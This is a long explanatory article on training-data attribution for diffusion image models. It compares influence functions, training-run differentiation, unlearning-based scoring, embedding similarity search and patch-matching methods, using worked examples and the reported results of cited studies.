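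Kronecker factors solve the curvature matrix problem, but the gradients remain full-sized. Mlodozeniec and colleagues reduce the burden by storing numbers at lower precision and comparing each training gradient with many queries before discarding it. They still need a backward pass for every training image at every sampled noise level.

The last row of the table shows how well a single retrained model predicts the average result of several models trained on the same subset, which gives a rough idea of how much room for improvement remains. K-FAC influence reaches a little over half of that score on the two CIFAR datasets and about four-fifths on ArtBench, where the retrained models also predict one another poorly.

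### Do the assumptions hold?

The derivation assumes that the weights sit at the single lowest point of the loss. Neural networks violate this assumption because their loss is not convex, so it has many low points, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. If the gradient is not zero, the equation at the start of the derivation fails. And if the loss curves downwards in some direction, the exact curvature matrix is negative in that direction, and the formula can predict a movement with the wrong sign.

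Zhu and Cangelosi give the usual practical solution, which is to use the Gauss–Newton matrix with damping. This matrix never has negative curvature, and damping makes it invertible. But the calculation then no longer estimates the result of retraining from scratch. It comes closer to estimating the proximal Bregman response function, which describes what would happen if training continued from the current weights with one example's importance changed and a penalty for moving far from the current model. Zhu and Cangelosi say that influence scores may correlate with this function even where they disagree with leave-one-out retraining. That supports the mathematics, but it doesn't answer an artist who asks what the model would have generated without a painting, because that question is about retraining.

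Influence functions are also harder to apply to large removals, because a first-order estimate describes only small changes. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that their influence functions overestimated how often removing a group of images would lower the loss on a generated sample, when in practice removal mostly raised it. They conclude that influence functions can identify important training images but do not accurately predict the size of the change, and they call for more work before anyone relies on these estimates in copyright cases.

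They also found that, with a large enough training set, the probability a model assigned to a generated image hardly depended on which half of the data they had removed. Any attribution method may therefore have little change in that probability to predict.

### Differentiating through the training run

Another reply to these objections is to stop assuming that training has reached a minimum. Training is a sequence of updates, each of which depends on the model's previous weights and the examples in the current batch. MAGIC, which Ilyas and Engstrom introduced in 2025, treats the whole sequence as one function and differentiates the final loss back through every update. This gives the exact rate at which the loss changes with each example's weight in that run. The method does not require a convex loss or a completed run, and it does not invert a curvature matrix.

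Long training runs are difficult for MAGIC. Lee and colleagues applied it to a language model with 86 million weights that trained for 30,518 steps. As they worked backwards, the gradient grew by 0.4–0.5% per step. Over the whole run, this compounds to a factor of at least 10⁵², far beyond the limit of about 10³⁸ for an ordinary 32-bit number, and 44.7% of the attribution scores overflowed. Capping the gradient's size kept the scores finite, but their LDS was 0.22 with one random seed and 0.17 with another, neither distinguishable from chance.

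Short stretches of training worked much better. With large batches, the LDS reached 0.90–0.99 on the same model, similar to the high scores on the 152-million-weight model in the previous section. It fell to −0.08 when Lee and colleagues extended the stretch to 400 steps. The predictions also failed with smaller batches, but batch size and the number of steps changed together in some of these tests, so their effects are hard to separate.

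MAGIC shows that first-order estimates can be very accurate when little training data is removed and the randomness is fixed. A simple product of gradients at one checkpoint scored near zero on the same tests, so following the training updates helped. But generative models train for many thousands of steps, and an exact derivative over that many steps can be useless for predicting the effect of actually removing data.

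### Why the wrong target can work better

For diffusion models, methods closer to the derivation often don't perform better, which suggests that the approximations aren't the main problem. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tried to predict changes in the evidence lower bound, a quantity that approximates the log probability of an image. The bound combines the same losses at different noise levels as the training loss, but weights them differently. Using the gradient of the bound gave an LDS of 13.6 on CIFAR-2. Substituting the gradient of the training loss, which is formally incorrect, raised the LDS to 27.1.

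D-TRAK drops the true noise ε from the denoising loss, ‖ε̂ − ε‖², and differentiates the squared size of the prediction, ‖ε̂‖². The network was never trained on that quantity, and nothing in the derivation justifies using it. With 100 noise levels, Lin and colleagues measured an LDS of 16.1 for D-TRAK on generated CIFAR-10 images, compared with 10.3 for TRAK.

Lin and colleagues argue that this happens because the loss compares two models only indirectly. Suppose the true noise in one pixel is 0, one model predicts +1 and another predicts −1. Both have a loss of 1, so the change in loss is zero, even though their predictions are as far apart as errors of that size allow. Deleting the true noise from the loss brings the comparison closer to the predictions themselves, but doesn't completely solve the problem, since +1 and −1 have the same square.

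Another, simpler reason may be random noise in the gradient of the denoising loss. This gradient multiplies the network's sensitivity to its weights by its current error, ε̂ − ε. In a well-trained network, much of that error comes from noise that no model could have predicted. D-TRAK instead multiplies the sensitivity by the prediction, ε̂, which probably varies less from one random draw to the next.

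DAS defines influence as the average squared difference between the noise predictions of the original model and a model trained without the example, and estimates that difference from gradients, errors and leverages. To test the idea, Lin and colleagues generated 60 images, removed 1,000 random training images before each retraining, and generated each image again. The size of the change in the image correlated more strongly with the change in noise predictions (0.49) than with the change in loss (0.26). Noise predictions should have some advantage in this test, because the sampler builds the image from them. The LDS of 23.7 that DAS reached on CIFAR-10 is more persuasive, because the reference there was the retrained models' losses rather than their noise predictions.

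### What matters in TID

Liu and colleagues (September 2026) took the same approach further with TID, the gradient-based method whose removal tests appeared in the previous section. TID differentiates the sum of all the network's outputs, with no loss involved. If g is that gradient for a particular noise level and draw of noise, and G is the Kronecker-factored curvature matrix, the attribution score is

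TID(z, q) = average over noise draws of [g(q)ᵀ G⁻¹ g(z)]².

The same noise goes into the query and every training image. The score cannot be negative because of the square. A high value means removing a training image would change the model's behaviour near the query, which could make the query more or less likely.

A strict derivation would also include each image's error, its leverage and the natural size of its gradient. TID omits the first two and rescales the gradients to equal length. Liu and colleagues tested each of these choices on CIFAR-10 by changing it and repeating the removal test. They report AUCs averaged over four measures of image similarity, with an AUC of 0.5 equal to chance.

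| Change to TID | Mean AUC | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.835 | |
| Differentiate the denoising loss | 0.757 | −9.3% |
| Differentiate the squared output, as D-TRAK does | 0.814 | −2.5% |
| Draw noise independently for each image | 0.758 | −9.2% |
| Keep the original gradient sizes | 0.783 | −6.2% |
| Use a sampled Gauss–Newton matrix | 0.792 | −5.1% |
| Restore the error term | 0.832 | −0.3% |
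| Restore the error and leverage terms | 0.838 | +0.3% |

The percentages understate the larger effects because random guessing would still score 0.5. Using the denoising loss or independent noise removes nearly a quarter of TID's advantage over chance. The smallest effects are probably not real differences, because TID's result has a standard error of 0.027 across six seeds, about nine times the effect of restoring the error and leverage terms.

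The example of the mean suggests why leverage matters so little. A correction changes a ranking only if it differs enough between examples to reorder them. If most training images have similar leverage, the correct formula and the simplified one select almost the same images.

Independent noise does more damage because a gradient depends on the noise as well as the image. Two similar images can have different gradients at different noise levels, and two unrelated images can look alike because both are mostly noise. Matching the noise removes that source of variation. The gain from equal gradient lengths may have a similar cause, since gradients at high noise levels can otherwise dominate the average.

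K-FAC influence differentiates the denoising loss and still beat D-TRAK in Mlodozeniec and colleagues' tests, so that loss is not always a bad target. Those tests measured changes in loss, whereas Liu and colleagues measured changes in pictures, which favours a target closer to what the model generates. The two groups also got different results for the curvature matrix. The sampled Gauss–Newton matrix lowered TID's result but was slightly better than the simpler alternative for K-FAC influence, with an LDS of 26.7 against 25.2. The best choice seems to depend on the target and the test, and it cannot be determined from the derivation alone.

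### Unlearning the query

If the measurement is the query's loss, swapping the query q and the training example z leaves the influence formula unchanged. To first order, removing a training example therefore has the same effect on the query as "removing" the query has on the training example, even though the query was never in the training set. This means we can change the model once for the query, rather than once for every training example, and see which training examples it then fits worse. Ko and colleagues named this idea the mirrored influence hypothesis in 2024.

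In the example with three numbers, suppose the query is 5 and the model starts at 3. The gradient of the loss on 5 is −2, so unlearning 5 moves the model by (1/3) × (−2), from 3 to about 2.33. We can then compare each training number's loss before and after the move.

| Training number | Change in the query's loss after retraining without the number | Influence estimate | Change in the number's own loss after unlearning 5 |
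|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | +4.13 | +2.00 | +2.22 |
| 2 | −0.88 | −0.67 | −0.44 |
| 1 | −1.50 | −1.33 | −1.11 |

All three methods rank the numbers in the same order, although the sizes differ. The last column needed a gradient only for the query. For the training numbers, calculating the loss twice was enough.

*Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* applies this to diffusion models under the name AbU, for attribution by unlearning. It changes the weights by

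(α/N) · F⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ*, q),

where α sets the size of the step and F, the Fisher information matrix, stands in for the curvature. One such step can be enough. The attribution score of a training image is the increase in its loss. AbU can also attribute part of a picture. For a generated image of a motorcycle beside a stop sign, the researchers unlearned only the pixels around one object at a time and retrieved different training images for each.

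The curvature matrix F is still essential, because raising the query's loss without it also makes the model forget unrelated things. When the researchers left F out, removing the 4,000 top-ranked images raised the query's loss by 0.0035, no more than removing random images did. With F, the increase was 0.0084 when they changed all the weights and 0.0098 when they changed only the weights that connect words in the prompt to features of the image. D-TRAK's substitute for the loss did not give AbU a similar gain.

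AbU keeps only the diagonal of F, so it ignores all interactions between weights. Wang and colleagues replaced the diagonal with EK-FAC and called the result AbU+. They report better attributions, but a single query over 100,000 training images takes about two hours.

MUCS, from Serrà and colleagues, uses ordinary fine-tuning instead of a curvature matrix. It continues to train the model on the original data while pushing up the loss on the query:

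minimise (loss on training data) − 0.2 × min(loss on query, loss of an untrained network).

The first term preserves what the model knows. The cap in the second removes any reward for pushing the query's loss beyond that of an untrained network, and fine-tuning stops when it gets within 5% of that level. MUCS then scores each training image by

(loss after − loss before) / (loss after + loss before),

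averaged over 100 noise draws. Dividing by the sum prevents images with unusually high losses from dominating the ranking.

Serrà and colleagues found that how they measured losses mattered more than the details of unlearning. On MS-COCO, using different noise for different measurements lowered the removal-test result by 19%, and replacing the ratio with a difference lowered it by 5.7%. No change to the unlearning step lowered it by more than 4.2%. Noise matching was therefore important for both TID and MUCS, although one compares gradients and the other losses.

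The evidence on AbU is inconsistent. In its own paper, it raised the query's loss more than any competing method. When Serrà and colleagues reimplemented it, its average AUCs were between 0.51 and 0.55 on three datasets, barely above chance. Their models had a different architecture, and they tuned AbU's settings on only one dataset, CIFAR-10, where the model takes no prompts. They suggest that AbU's settings are hard to choose. Their result is not conclusive, but a method this hard to transfer is risky to use on a model too large for retraining tests.

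### Why the work starts again for each query

Unlearning the query removes the need for training gradients, but it still requires measuring the loss on every training image. On MS-COCO, MUCS measures the unlearned model's loss on 118,287 images with 100 noise draws each, or 11.8 million forward passes, while the fine-tuning averages only 109 steps. AbU uses far fewer noise levels, but measuring losses across the training set is its bottleneck too.

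Each new query requires a new unlearned model, so losses measured with an earlier one can't be reused. Researchers could store the original model's losses, which do not depend on the query, but they would still have to compute the unlearned model's losses for each query. Processing many queries together saves little computation because each query has its own altered weights.

TID has a milder version of this problem. Its training gradients do not depend on the query, so one pass through the training set is enough for a large batch of queries. Storing the gradients is impractical because TID must compare the query and the training image at each noise draw before averaging. Liu and colleagues estimate that storing the factors for CIFAR-10 would take around a petabyte, so they either recompute the factors for each batch or avoid them by training a fast model to imitate TID.

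TRAK, D-TRAK and DAS project their training gradients to fewer dimensions and average them over noise levels, which makes them small enough to store. Scoring a new query then takes only its own gradient and a set of multiplications. Both steps lose information, however. Projection distorts the gradients, and averaging before the comparison prevents the methods from comparing gradients under matching noise, which helped TID and MUCS.

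All of these methods need less computation if they score fewer training images. Lin and colleagues used CLIP to select the 1,000 training images most similar to the query, then calculated DAS for those and gave the rest a score of zero. They report that this works well on CIFAR-2, where 1,000 images are a fifth of the training set. In a much larger dataset, this shortcut would discard nearly all the images before calculating any gradients, so it would work only if the influential images also looked like the query.

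## Does similarity reveal influence?

Similarity search is the simplest attribution method that needs no weight gradients. It assumes that the training images most similar to a generated image influenced it most. Lin and colleagues made a weaker form of this assumption when they computed gradients only for the 1,000 training images closest to the query.

The search has three steps:

1. Run every training image through an image encoder and store the resulting embedding.
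2. Run the query through the same encoder.
3. Score each training image by its cosine similarity to the query, and sort.

If φ(x) is the embedding of image x, the score is

cos(q, z) = φ(q) · φ(z) / (‖φ(q)‖ ‖φ(z)‖),

which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Dividing by the lengths stops images with long vectors from ranking highly for every query. Only the first step touches the whole training set, and it happens once.

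The encoder determines which images count as similar. The crudest option is to skip the encoder and use the image's pixel values as the vector (3,072 of them for a CIFAR-10 image). Images then score as similar when they have the same colours in the same places, so moving an object across the frame can sharply lower the score. CLIP was trained on captioned images, so it tends to group images by what a caption would mention. DINO was trained on images alone, to produce similar vectors for different crops of the same image.

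### Tuning an encoder for attribution

These encoders were not designed for attribution. Wang, Efros and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, tried to adapt them using generated images with a known source. Their method, attribution by customisation (AbC), fine-tunes Stable Diffusion for about six minutes on one photograph of an object or a handful of pictures in one style. The customised model then generates new images of that object or in that style, so the added pictures must have influenced the results. The researchers built more than 18,000 such models and generated over 4 million images.

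They first tested untuned encoders by using each one to search for the added pictures among a million random images from LAION, a huge collection of captioned pictures from the web. Random guessing would put about one in 100,000 sources in the top ten. Depending on the encoder, the top ten contained 19–55% of the sources for objects and 17–23% for styles. ALADIN, which is specialised for artistic style, did worse than CLIP and DINO even on styles. The copy detector SSCD also did badly, because the generated images often differed a lot from their sources.

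The researchers then trained a linear layer on top of each encoder to pull a generated image's vector towards its source's vector and away from those of other images' sources. They took these other sources from the customisation data rather than from LAION, where the layer could have succeeded just by telling the two datasets apart. Tuning improved retrieval, including for object classes and artists the layer had not seen.

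This test favours similarity more than ordinary attribution would. The researchers discarded object categories in which the customised model failed to reproduce the source faithfully, which removed many cases where a picture influenced the output without resembling it. Customisation also gives a few pictures unusual weight. When the researchers fine-tuned on 10 or 100 unrelated photographs instead, an encoder's score on the original test still predicted its performance well, but the prediction was weaker with 1,000 photographs.

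Even when the source is known, a single similarity score can mix up different kinds of influence. A generated charcoal drawing of a bird could reasonably be attributed both to charcoal drawings, for the style, and to photographs of birds, for the object. *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* reports that AbC-tuned encoders sometimes confuse images related to the style with images related to the object.

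### From matches to values

A ranking for one query does not give a training image's value across everything a model generates. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *GMValuator*, add up matches over many generated images. For each one, GMValuator uses compressed CLIP embeddings to find a shortlist of training images. It then reorders the shortlist with a slower measure of visual distance, such as DreamSim, and keeps the k closest. The value of a training image z is

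value(z) = Σⱼ qⱼ · exp(−d(z, j)) / Σ exp(−d(y, j)).

The outer sum covers the generated images j that have z among their k closest matches, and the sum in the denominator covers all k matches y. The distance between z and j is d(z, j), and qⱼ is image j's quality rating, from 0 to 1, so poor images contribute less credit.

Suppose k is 3, the closest training images lie at distances of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, and the quality rating is 0.8. The three images receive credits of 0.35, 0.28 and 0.17, which add up to 0.8. Adding 5 to all three distances would leave the credits unchanged, because the formula depends only on the differences between distances. It therefore assigns as much total credit for a sharp picture that resembles nothing in the training set as for a near-copy of a training image.

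Duplicates cause another problem for payment. If the owner of the closest image submits a second copy, the copy pushes the third image off the list and the owner's total rises from 0.35 to 0.57. Yang and colleagues assume a training set without duplicates, but near-duplicates would have almost the same effect.

The tests of GMValuator mostly check whether the matches look sensible. For CIFAR-10 images from a diffusion model, 79% of the top 30 matches belonged to the same class as the generated image. In another test, GMValuator gave low values to 100 noisy digits added to a dataset of handwritten digits. A good similarity search should pass both tests whether or not the images it finds affected the model. None of the tests involved retraining a model without the high-value images.

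Another of their experiments shows a clear failure, although they present it as support. They trained generators on half of the aeroplane pictures in CIFAR-10 and then valued both halves. The unused half had no influence, so its value should have been zero. With BigGAN, an older type of generator, the unused pictures received an average value of 0.32, compared with 1.63 for the training pictures. With a diffusion model, the averages were 0.03 and 0.37. The training pictures did score much higher, but the researchers had chosen halves that did not overlap in a map of the embeddings, which made them easier to tell apart. If an unused picture closely resembled the training pictures, GMValuator could not detect that it had been left out of training.

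### The evidence from retraining

Zhao and colleagues used the linear datamodeling score (LDS) to compare similarity with several gradient methods. The simplest gradient baseline compares the query's gradient with each training image's gradient. TracInCP averages the products of these gradients over four checkpoints saved during training, and GAS averages their cosine similarities instead. The table gives LDS multiplied by 100, first for real images held out from training and then for generated images. CelebA is a dataset of celebrity photographs.

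| Method | CIFAR-2, real / generated | CIFAR-10, real / generated | CelebA, real / generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, cosine | 7.87 / 5.44 | 2.71 / 2.61 | 6.16 / 4.38 |
| CLIP, cosine | 8.54 / 4.01 | 3.39 / 1.69 | 10.92 / 3.03 |
| Gradients, dot product | 5.14 / 2.80 | 0.79 / 0.74 | 3.82 / 3.83 |
| Gradients, cosine | 5.08 / 2.78 | 0.66 / 0.58 | 3.65 / 3.86 |
| TracInCP | 6.26 / 3.76 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 5.14 / 5.18 |
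| GAS | 5.78 / 3.34 | 0.89 / 0.90 | 5.44 / 4.69 |
| TRAK | 11.42 / 5.78 | 2.93 / 2.20 | 11.28 / 7.02 |

The results on real images support similarity reasonably well. On CIFAR-2, CLIP scored 8.54, above raw gradient similarity at about 5 and TracInCP at 6.26, but below TRAK at 11.42. On the other two datasets, it also beat the basic gradient methods and roughly matched TRAK. CLIP never used the diffusion model, so access to the model's weights does not guarantee better attribution.

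The case for similarity is weaker for generated images, which are the ones people usually want to attribute. On CIFAR-2, the gap between CLIP and TRAK narrowed from 2.88 points on real images to 1.77 on generated ones, but only because both scores fell. CLIP's score dropped from about 75% of TRAK's to 69%. On CelebA, the gap widened from 0.36 to 3.99 points, and CLIP fell below every gradient method in the table.

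Comparing plain pixels also works better than using CLIP on generated images from all three datasets, although the difference on CelebA is within the margin of error. This may be because the reference is the diffusion model's loss, which these models calculate on pixels. CLIP ignores many of the details that affect that loss.

TRAK is a fairly weak baseline here too. It scored 2.2 on generated CIFAR-10 images, far below its score when Lin and colleagues ran it with 100 noise levels. On the same images, Zhao and colleagues measured 11.1 for D-TRAK and 7.4 for their data-only method, which compares small patches instead of whole images. CLIP's score of 1.7 is therefore low even for a method that never uses the generator.

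### What similarity leaves out

The cosine formula contains only the query and one training image, z. If we deleted all the other images, or added a thousand copies of z, z would keep the same score. Its counterfactual influence would change in both cases, because it depends on what the model could have learned from the rest of the training set. In the twin-character experiment by Murata and colleagues, a similarity search would have ranked both near-duplicates highly, although removing either one changed little.

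Images that look nothing like the query can also influence it, because they teach the model features that many pictures share. Suppose a customised model generates a watercolour of someone's cat. The model learned what the cat looks like from the owner's photograph, but it learned about watercolour from its original training data. Wang and colleagues note in the AbC paper that the original training images also influence the outputs of customised models. A whole-image similarity score will miss much of this influence when it is spread thinly over thousands of pictures of other subjects.

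A generic encoder's embeddings also don't reflect how the generator learned. CLIP gives a painting the same vector whether the generator trained on it once or a hundred times, and whether or not its caption was accurate.

### Exact influence in a different experiment

Similarity does have a counterfactual interpretation, which Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) derive in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* Take a fixed embedding φ and put a linear readout on top of it, f(x) = w · φ(x), where only the weights w can change. Now train this readout for one step on the example z, with the loss −f(z), which rewards a higher output on z:

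- The gradient of the loss with respect to w is −φ(z).
- One step of size η therefore changes the weights to w′ = w + η φ(z).
- The output on the query changes by w′ · φ(q) − w · φ(q) = η φ(z) · φ(q).

The last line is the similarity between the embeddings times a constant that is the same for every training example. If the embeddings have length 1, this similarity is the cosine similarity. The derivation uses no approximations, so similarity exactly measures influence in this experiment.

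But the experiment has little in common with retraining a generator without z. It adds a training step on z instead of removing z. Only the readout changes, so the experiment doesn't measure any effect z had on the features. The loss has no minimum, so there is no point at which the readout has learned enough from z, and no other training example can make z redundant. If φ is CLIP, the experiment doesn't involve the generator at all.

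Equally similar training examples can influence a prediction differently. Suppose a linear model has a single weight, w, chosen to minimise the squared error. Two training examples and the query all have an embedding of 1, so both examples get the same similarity score whatever their targets are. If the targets are 3 and −1, fitting both examples gives w = 1. Removing the first changes w to −1 and removing the second changes it to 3, so the two removals move the prediction in opposite directions. If both targets are 3, removing either example changes nothing.

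Li and colleagues use this kind of contrast to separate two reasons attribution methods disagree. The methods may be estimating different quantities, which Li and colleagues call specification mismatch, or estimating the same quantity with different accuracy. Three things define the quantity: the behaviour to explain, the change to the training data, and the way the model responds to that change. The table shows how they classify some familiar methods.

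| Method | Behaviour | Change to the data | Model's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature similarity | Readout's output on the query | Add a loss that rewards a higher output on z | One training step |
| Gradient similarity | Loss on the query | Give z more weight | One training step |
| Influence functions | Loss on the query | Give z very slightly more weight | Move to the nearby minimum |
| Leave-one-out | Any chosen measurement | Remove z | Full retraining |

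More computation can improve a poor result caused by approximation error, but not one caused by a mismatch. A better encoder cannot fix a mismatch either if it is better at something else. In AbC, for example, tuning on customised models made CLIP and DINO better at finding the sources of customised images. But when Wang and colleagues later removed the top-ranked images and retrained the generator, tuned CLIP did only slightly better than the original, and tuned DINO hardly differed from the original.

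### How much does the question matter?

To measure the effect of the question alone, Li and colleagues needed a model for which they could calculate the answers accurately. They chose logistic regression because its loss has a single minimum, and trained it on 20,000 small pictures of clothing from the FashionMNIST dataset. For each of 1,000 queries, they ranked 1,000 candidate training examples, changing one part of the question at a time.

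The comparison of rankings used Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings have a τ of 1, and unrelated ones have a τ of about 0.

| Part of the question | Rankings compared | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss and margin over the strongest rival class | 0.747 |
| Behaviour | Loss and raw score of the correct class | 0.408 |
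| Change to the data | Removing an example and changing its weight very slightly (10⁻⁵) | 0.980 |
| Change to the data | Removing an example and changing its weight much more (10⁻¹) | 0.771 |
| Model's response | One training step and five steps | 0.957 |
| Model's response | One training step and moving to the new minimum | 0.043 |

The last row matters most for similarity search. Both rankings used the same loss and gave the same example more weight, yet they agreed on only about 52% of pairs. As the model settles at its new minimum, the other training examples can cancel or amplify the effect of the first step. The experiment did not test feature similarity itself, but logistic regression is a linear readout, so it is close to the setting in which similarity is exact. If one-step influence predicts the new minimum so poorly even there, the derivation gives no reason to expect similarity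 to predict what happens when a large generator trains from scratch.

A small neural network trained on CIFAR-10 gave similar results for behaviour (0.944 and 0.501) and for the model's response (0.970 and 0.058). The comparison between removing and reweighting an example was near zero (−0.052 and 0.060 for two sizes of reweighting). That result is hard to interpret because the scores had the same sign for only 5% and 11% of candidates, when chance would give about half.

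Li and colleagues also varied the approximation while keeping the question fixed. First-order estimates of a training step's effect on the loss ranked examples less accurately as the step grew, but estimates of its effect on the raw class score stayed accurate, because in logistic regression that score is linear in the model's parameters. Influence functions also became less accurate as the change in an example's weight increased.

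### Putting the training signal back

Using the trained model's own features instead of CLIP does not solve the problem by itself. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with a label noise rate of 20% and tested how well different methods found the wrong labels. Similarity between the classifier's own features gave an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.216, compared with 0.198 for a random ordering and 0.345–0.602 for the gradient methods. When they removed the top 10% of examples chosen by similarity and retrained, accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points, compared with 1.7 after random removal. Removing the examples chosen by the best gradient method raised accuracy by 3.2 points.

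Similarity misses these errors because it ignores the labels. A photograph of a horse has the same features whether its label is "horse" or "ship", but the wrong label changes the model differently during training. Li and colleagues added this information by combining each similarity with a training signal, which measures how the loss on the training example changes with the model's output. For a classifier, this signal is the predicted probabilities minus the label, so computing it takes only a forward pass. Adding the signal raised the score from 0.218 to 0.337 in a separate set of runs. Most of the gradient methods still scored higher, but this method requires no weight gradients.

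The gain was much larger with Qwen3-8B, a language model fine-tuned on science questions, some with wrong answers. Similarity alone scored 0.100 at finding the wrong answers, about the same as random guessing. Adding either the training signal or a matching signal for the query's behaviour was not enough, but adding both raised the score to 0.984 in the best layer tested, though only to 0.557 in the last layer.

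These tests involved finding wrong labels and answers, and an example's error is an obvious clue to those. Using the error may help less with image generators, since adding each training image's error back into TID hardly changed its results.

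## How does patch matching estimate influence from the data alone?

Patch matching is a form of similarity search that compares small pieces of images instead of whole ones. It also replaces cosine similarity with a formula from diffusion theory, in which a training image's score depends on the other training images. The main method is Nonparametric Diffusion Attribution (NDA), from Zhao and colleagues. NDA needs the generated image and the training data but not the generator, because its formula describes how a diffusion model with certain built-in limits would behave given those data.

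### The ideal score for a finite dataset

Adding noise to a training image z at step t shrinks it to √aₜ · z and adds random noise with variance 1 − aₜ. With N training images, the noisy images therefore follow a mixture of N bell curves, each centred on one shrunken training image:

p(xₜ) = (1/N) · Σₙ Normal(xₜ; √aₜ · zₙ, 1 − aₜ).

The score function is the gradient of log p, which equals the gradient of p divided by p. The gradient of each bell curve is its height at xₜ multiplied by (√aₜ · zₙ − xₜ) / (1 − aₜ), an arrow from the noisy image towards the centre of the curve. Dividing by the total height gives

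score(xₜ, t) = Σₙ wₙ · (√aₜ · zₙ − xₜ) / (1 − aₜ),

wₙ = exp(−‖xₜ − √aₜ · zₙ‖² / 2(1 − aₜ)) / Σₘ exp(−‖xₜ − √aₜ · zₘ‖² / 2(1 − aₜ)).

The matching weight wₙ is the probability that the noisy image began as training image n. These weights are unrelated to the weights of a network. They are positive and add up to 1, so the ideal score is a weighted average of pulls towards the training images.

Suppose the training set contains only −1 and +1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the noisy value is 0.5, and we ignore the shrinking. The squared distances are 2.25 and 0.25, so the two exponentials are exp(−1.125) = 0.325 and exp(−0.125) = 0.882. Dividing each by their sum gives matching weights of 0.269 for −1 and 0.731 for +1. The best guess at the clean value is −0.269 + 0.731 = 0.462, and the score is 0.462 − 0.5 = −0.038.

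The matching weights don't measure the effect of removing a training example, even in this tiny case. Removing +1 moves the guess from 0.462 to −1, a change of 1.46. If we add a second copy of +1 to the training set, each copy gets a matching weight of 0.422 and the guess rises to 0.689. Removing one copy then lowers the guess by only 0.23. The duplicate therefore cuts the matching weight by 42% but the effect of removal by 84%. As attribution scores, matching weights are better than cosine similarity, which the duplicate would not have changed at all, but they still overstate the influence of an example with a close duplicate.

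### Why the ideal denoiser only copies

As the noise shrinks, the matching weights concentrate on one example. At the same noisy value of 0.5, halving the noise raises the weight on +1 from 0.731 to 0.982, and with a standard deviation of 0.1 the weight on −1 is effectively zero. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, describe a feedback loop in which a sample that gets closer to one training image gives that image more weight, which moves the sample closer still. By the end of generation, the sample has become a copy of a single training image.

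A network with the lowest possible training loss would therefore generate only copies, but most trained networks don't. In *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026) started the ideal denoiser and a trained CIFAR-10 network from the same noise and compared the finished images using r², which is 1 for a perfect match. The ideal denoiser scored −0.14, worse than guessing the average pixel value everywhere. A second trained network with a different architecture scored 0.93 against the first, so trained networks depart from copying in much the same way.

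### Making new images from old patches

Kamb and Ganguli argue that a convolutional network cannot represent the ideal score. Its output at each pixel depends only on a limited neighbourhood of the input, a property called locality. The network also applies the same operation at every position, so shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. This translation symmetry fails only near the borders, where padding makes the output depend on position.

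Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best possible denoiser under each restriction. With translation symmetry alone, it can generate only shifted copies of training images. With locality alone, each pixel compares its surroundings with the same position in every training image, so the left side of a picture can follow one image and the right side another. With both restrictions, each pixel can match patches from any position in any training image. Its score is

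score(xₜ, t, ℓ) = Σᵤ w(u, ℓ) · (√aₜ · u₀ − xₜ,ℓ) / (1 − aₜ),

where xₜ,ℓ is the noisy value at pixel ℓ, the sum covers every patch u in the training set, and u₀ is the pixel at the centre of u. The matching weight w(u, ℓ) uses the earlier formula, with the patch around ℓ in place of the whole noisy image and u in place of a whole training image.

Kamb and Ganguli's simplest example has one all-black and one all-white training image. The ideal denoiser can generate only those two images, but a denoiser with 3×3 patches can generate any black-and-white pattern in which each pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it. The number of such patterns grows exponentially with image size. In general, each finished pixel takes the value at the centre of the training patch most similar to the patch around it. Kamb and Ganguli call an image built this way a patch mosaic.

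The patches have to shrink as generation proceeds. When the researchers measured which input pixels affected each pixel of a trained network's output, they found a wide neighbourhood at high noise and one less than about five pixels across near the end. Distant parts of a picture can't affect each other at that stage, which would explain why networks trained on pictures of clothes sometimes generate trousers with three legs. The patch-based denoiser produces the same mistakes from the same noise.

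Kamb and Ganguli fitted the patch size at each noise level to the network and got median r² values of 0.89–0.96 for networks built only from convolutions. For a CIFAR-10 network with attention layers, which let distant parts of an image exchange information, r² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the ideal denoiser. The 0.77 result is more relevant to NDA because Zhao and colleagues tested NDA on a U-Net of the original diffusion design, which has attention layers.

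Niedoba and colleagues reimplemented the patch-based denoiser, and it scored 0.66 against their CIFAR-10 network. A Wiener filter, the best linear denoiser, scored 0.72 on the same test. It uses only the average and the correlations of the pixels across the dataset, so it cannot single out any training patch. Some other patch-based denoisers had a lower squared error than the Wiener filter, so patches do help. But much of what trained networks have in common may come from statistics to which every training image contributes a little.

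### From a denoiser to an attribution score

NDA takes the matching weights from the patch-based denoiser and adds them up for each training image:

1. Add noise to the query at steps 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 out of 1,000.
2. At each step, cut out a square patch around every pixel of the noisy query, filling in zeros beyond the edges.
3. Compare it with every patch in the training set and compute the matching weights, which add up to 1 across the whole training set.
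4. Repeat the comparison at half the resolution, and take a weighted average of the two results for each training patch.
5. For each training image, add up its 100 largest weights.
6. Sum over all the pixels in the query, and average over the five noise steps.

As a formula,

NDA(q, z) = average over t of Σ over ℓ, Σ over the top 100 patches u in z, of γₜ · w(u, ℓ) + (1 − γₜ) · ŵ(u, ℓ),

where ŵ is the matching weight at half resolution and γₜ sets the balance between the two resolutions.

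The noise level controls how strict the matching is. At step 100, a training patch must be very close to the query's patch to get much weight, but by step 500 the weight is spread over many rough matches. Zhao and colleagues found that the patch size whose scores best predicted the results of retraining on CIFAR-2 was 5 pixels at step 100, 7 at step 200, 9 at step 300, and 21 at steps 400 and 500. Kamb and Ganguli found the same trend by examining networks directly. This agreement between two different methods is some of the better evidence that NDA captures part of how diffusion models work and is more than a well-tuned similarity measure.

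From step 600 onwards, the scores predicted the results of retraining much less well at every patch size, because too little of the query remained under the noise. Combining two resolutions helped most at low noise. Zhao and colleagues varied the number of patches kept per training image from 1 to 500, and 100 was generally best. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 patches, so keeping 100 discards more than 90% of them. This limit may help because it stops an image with a large plain background from getting credit for hundreds of weak matches.

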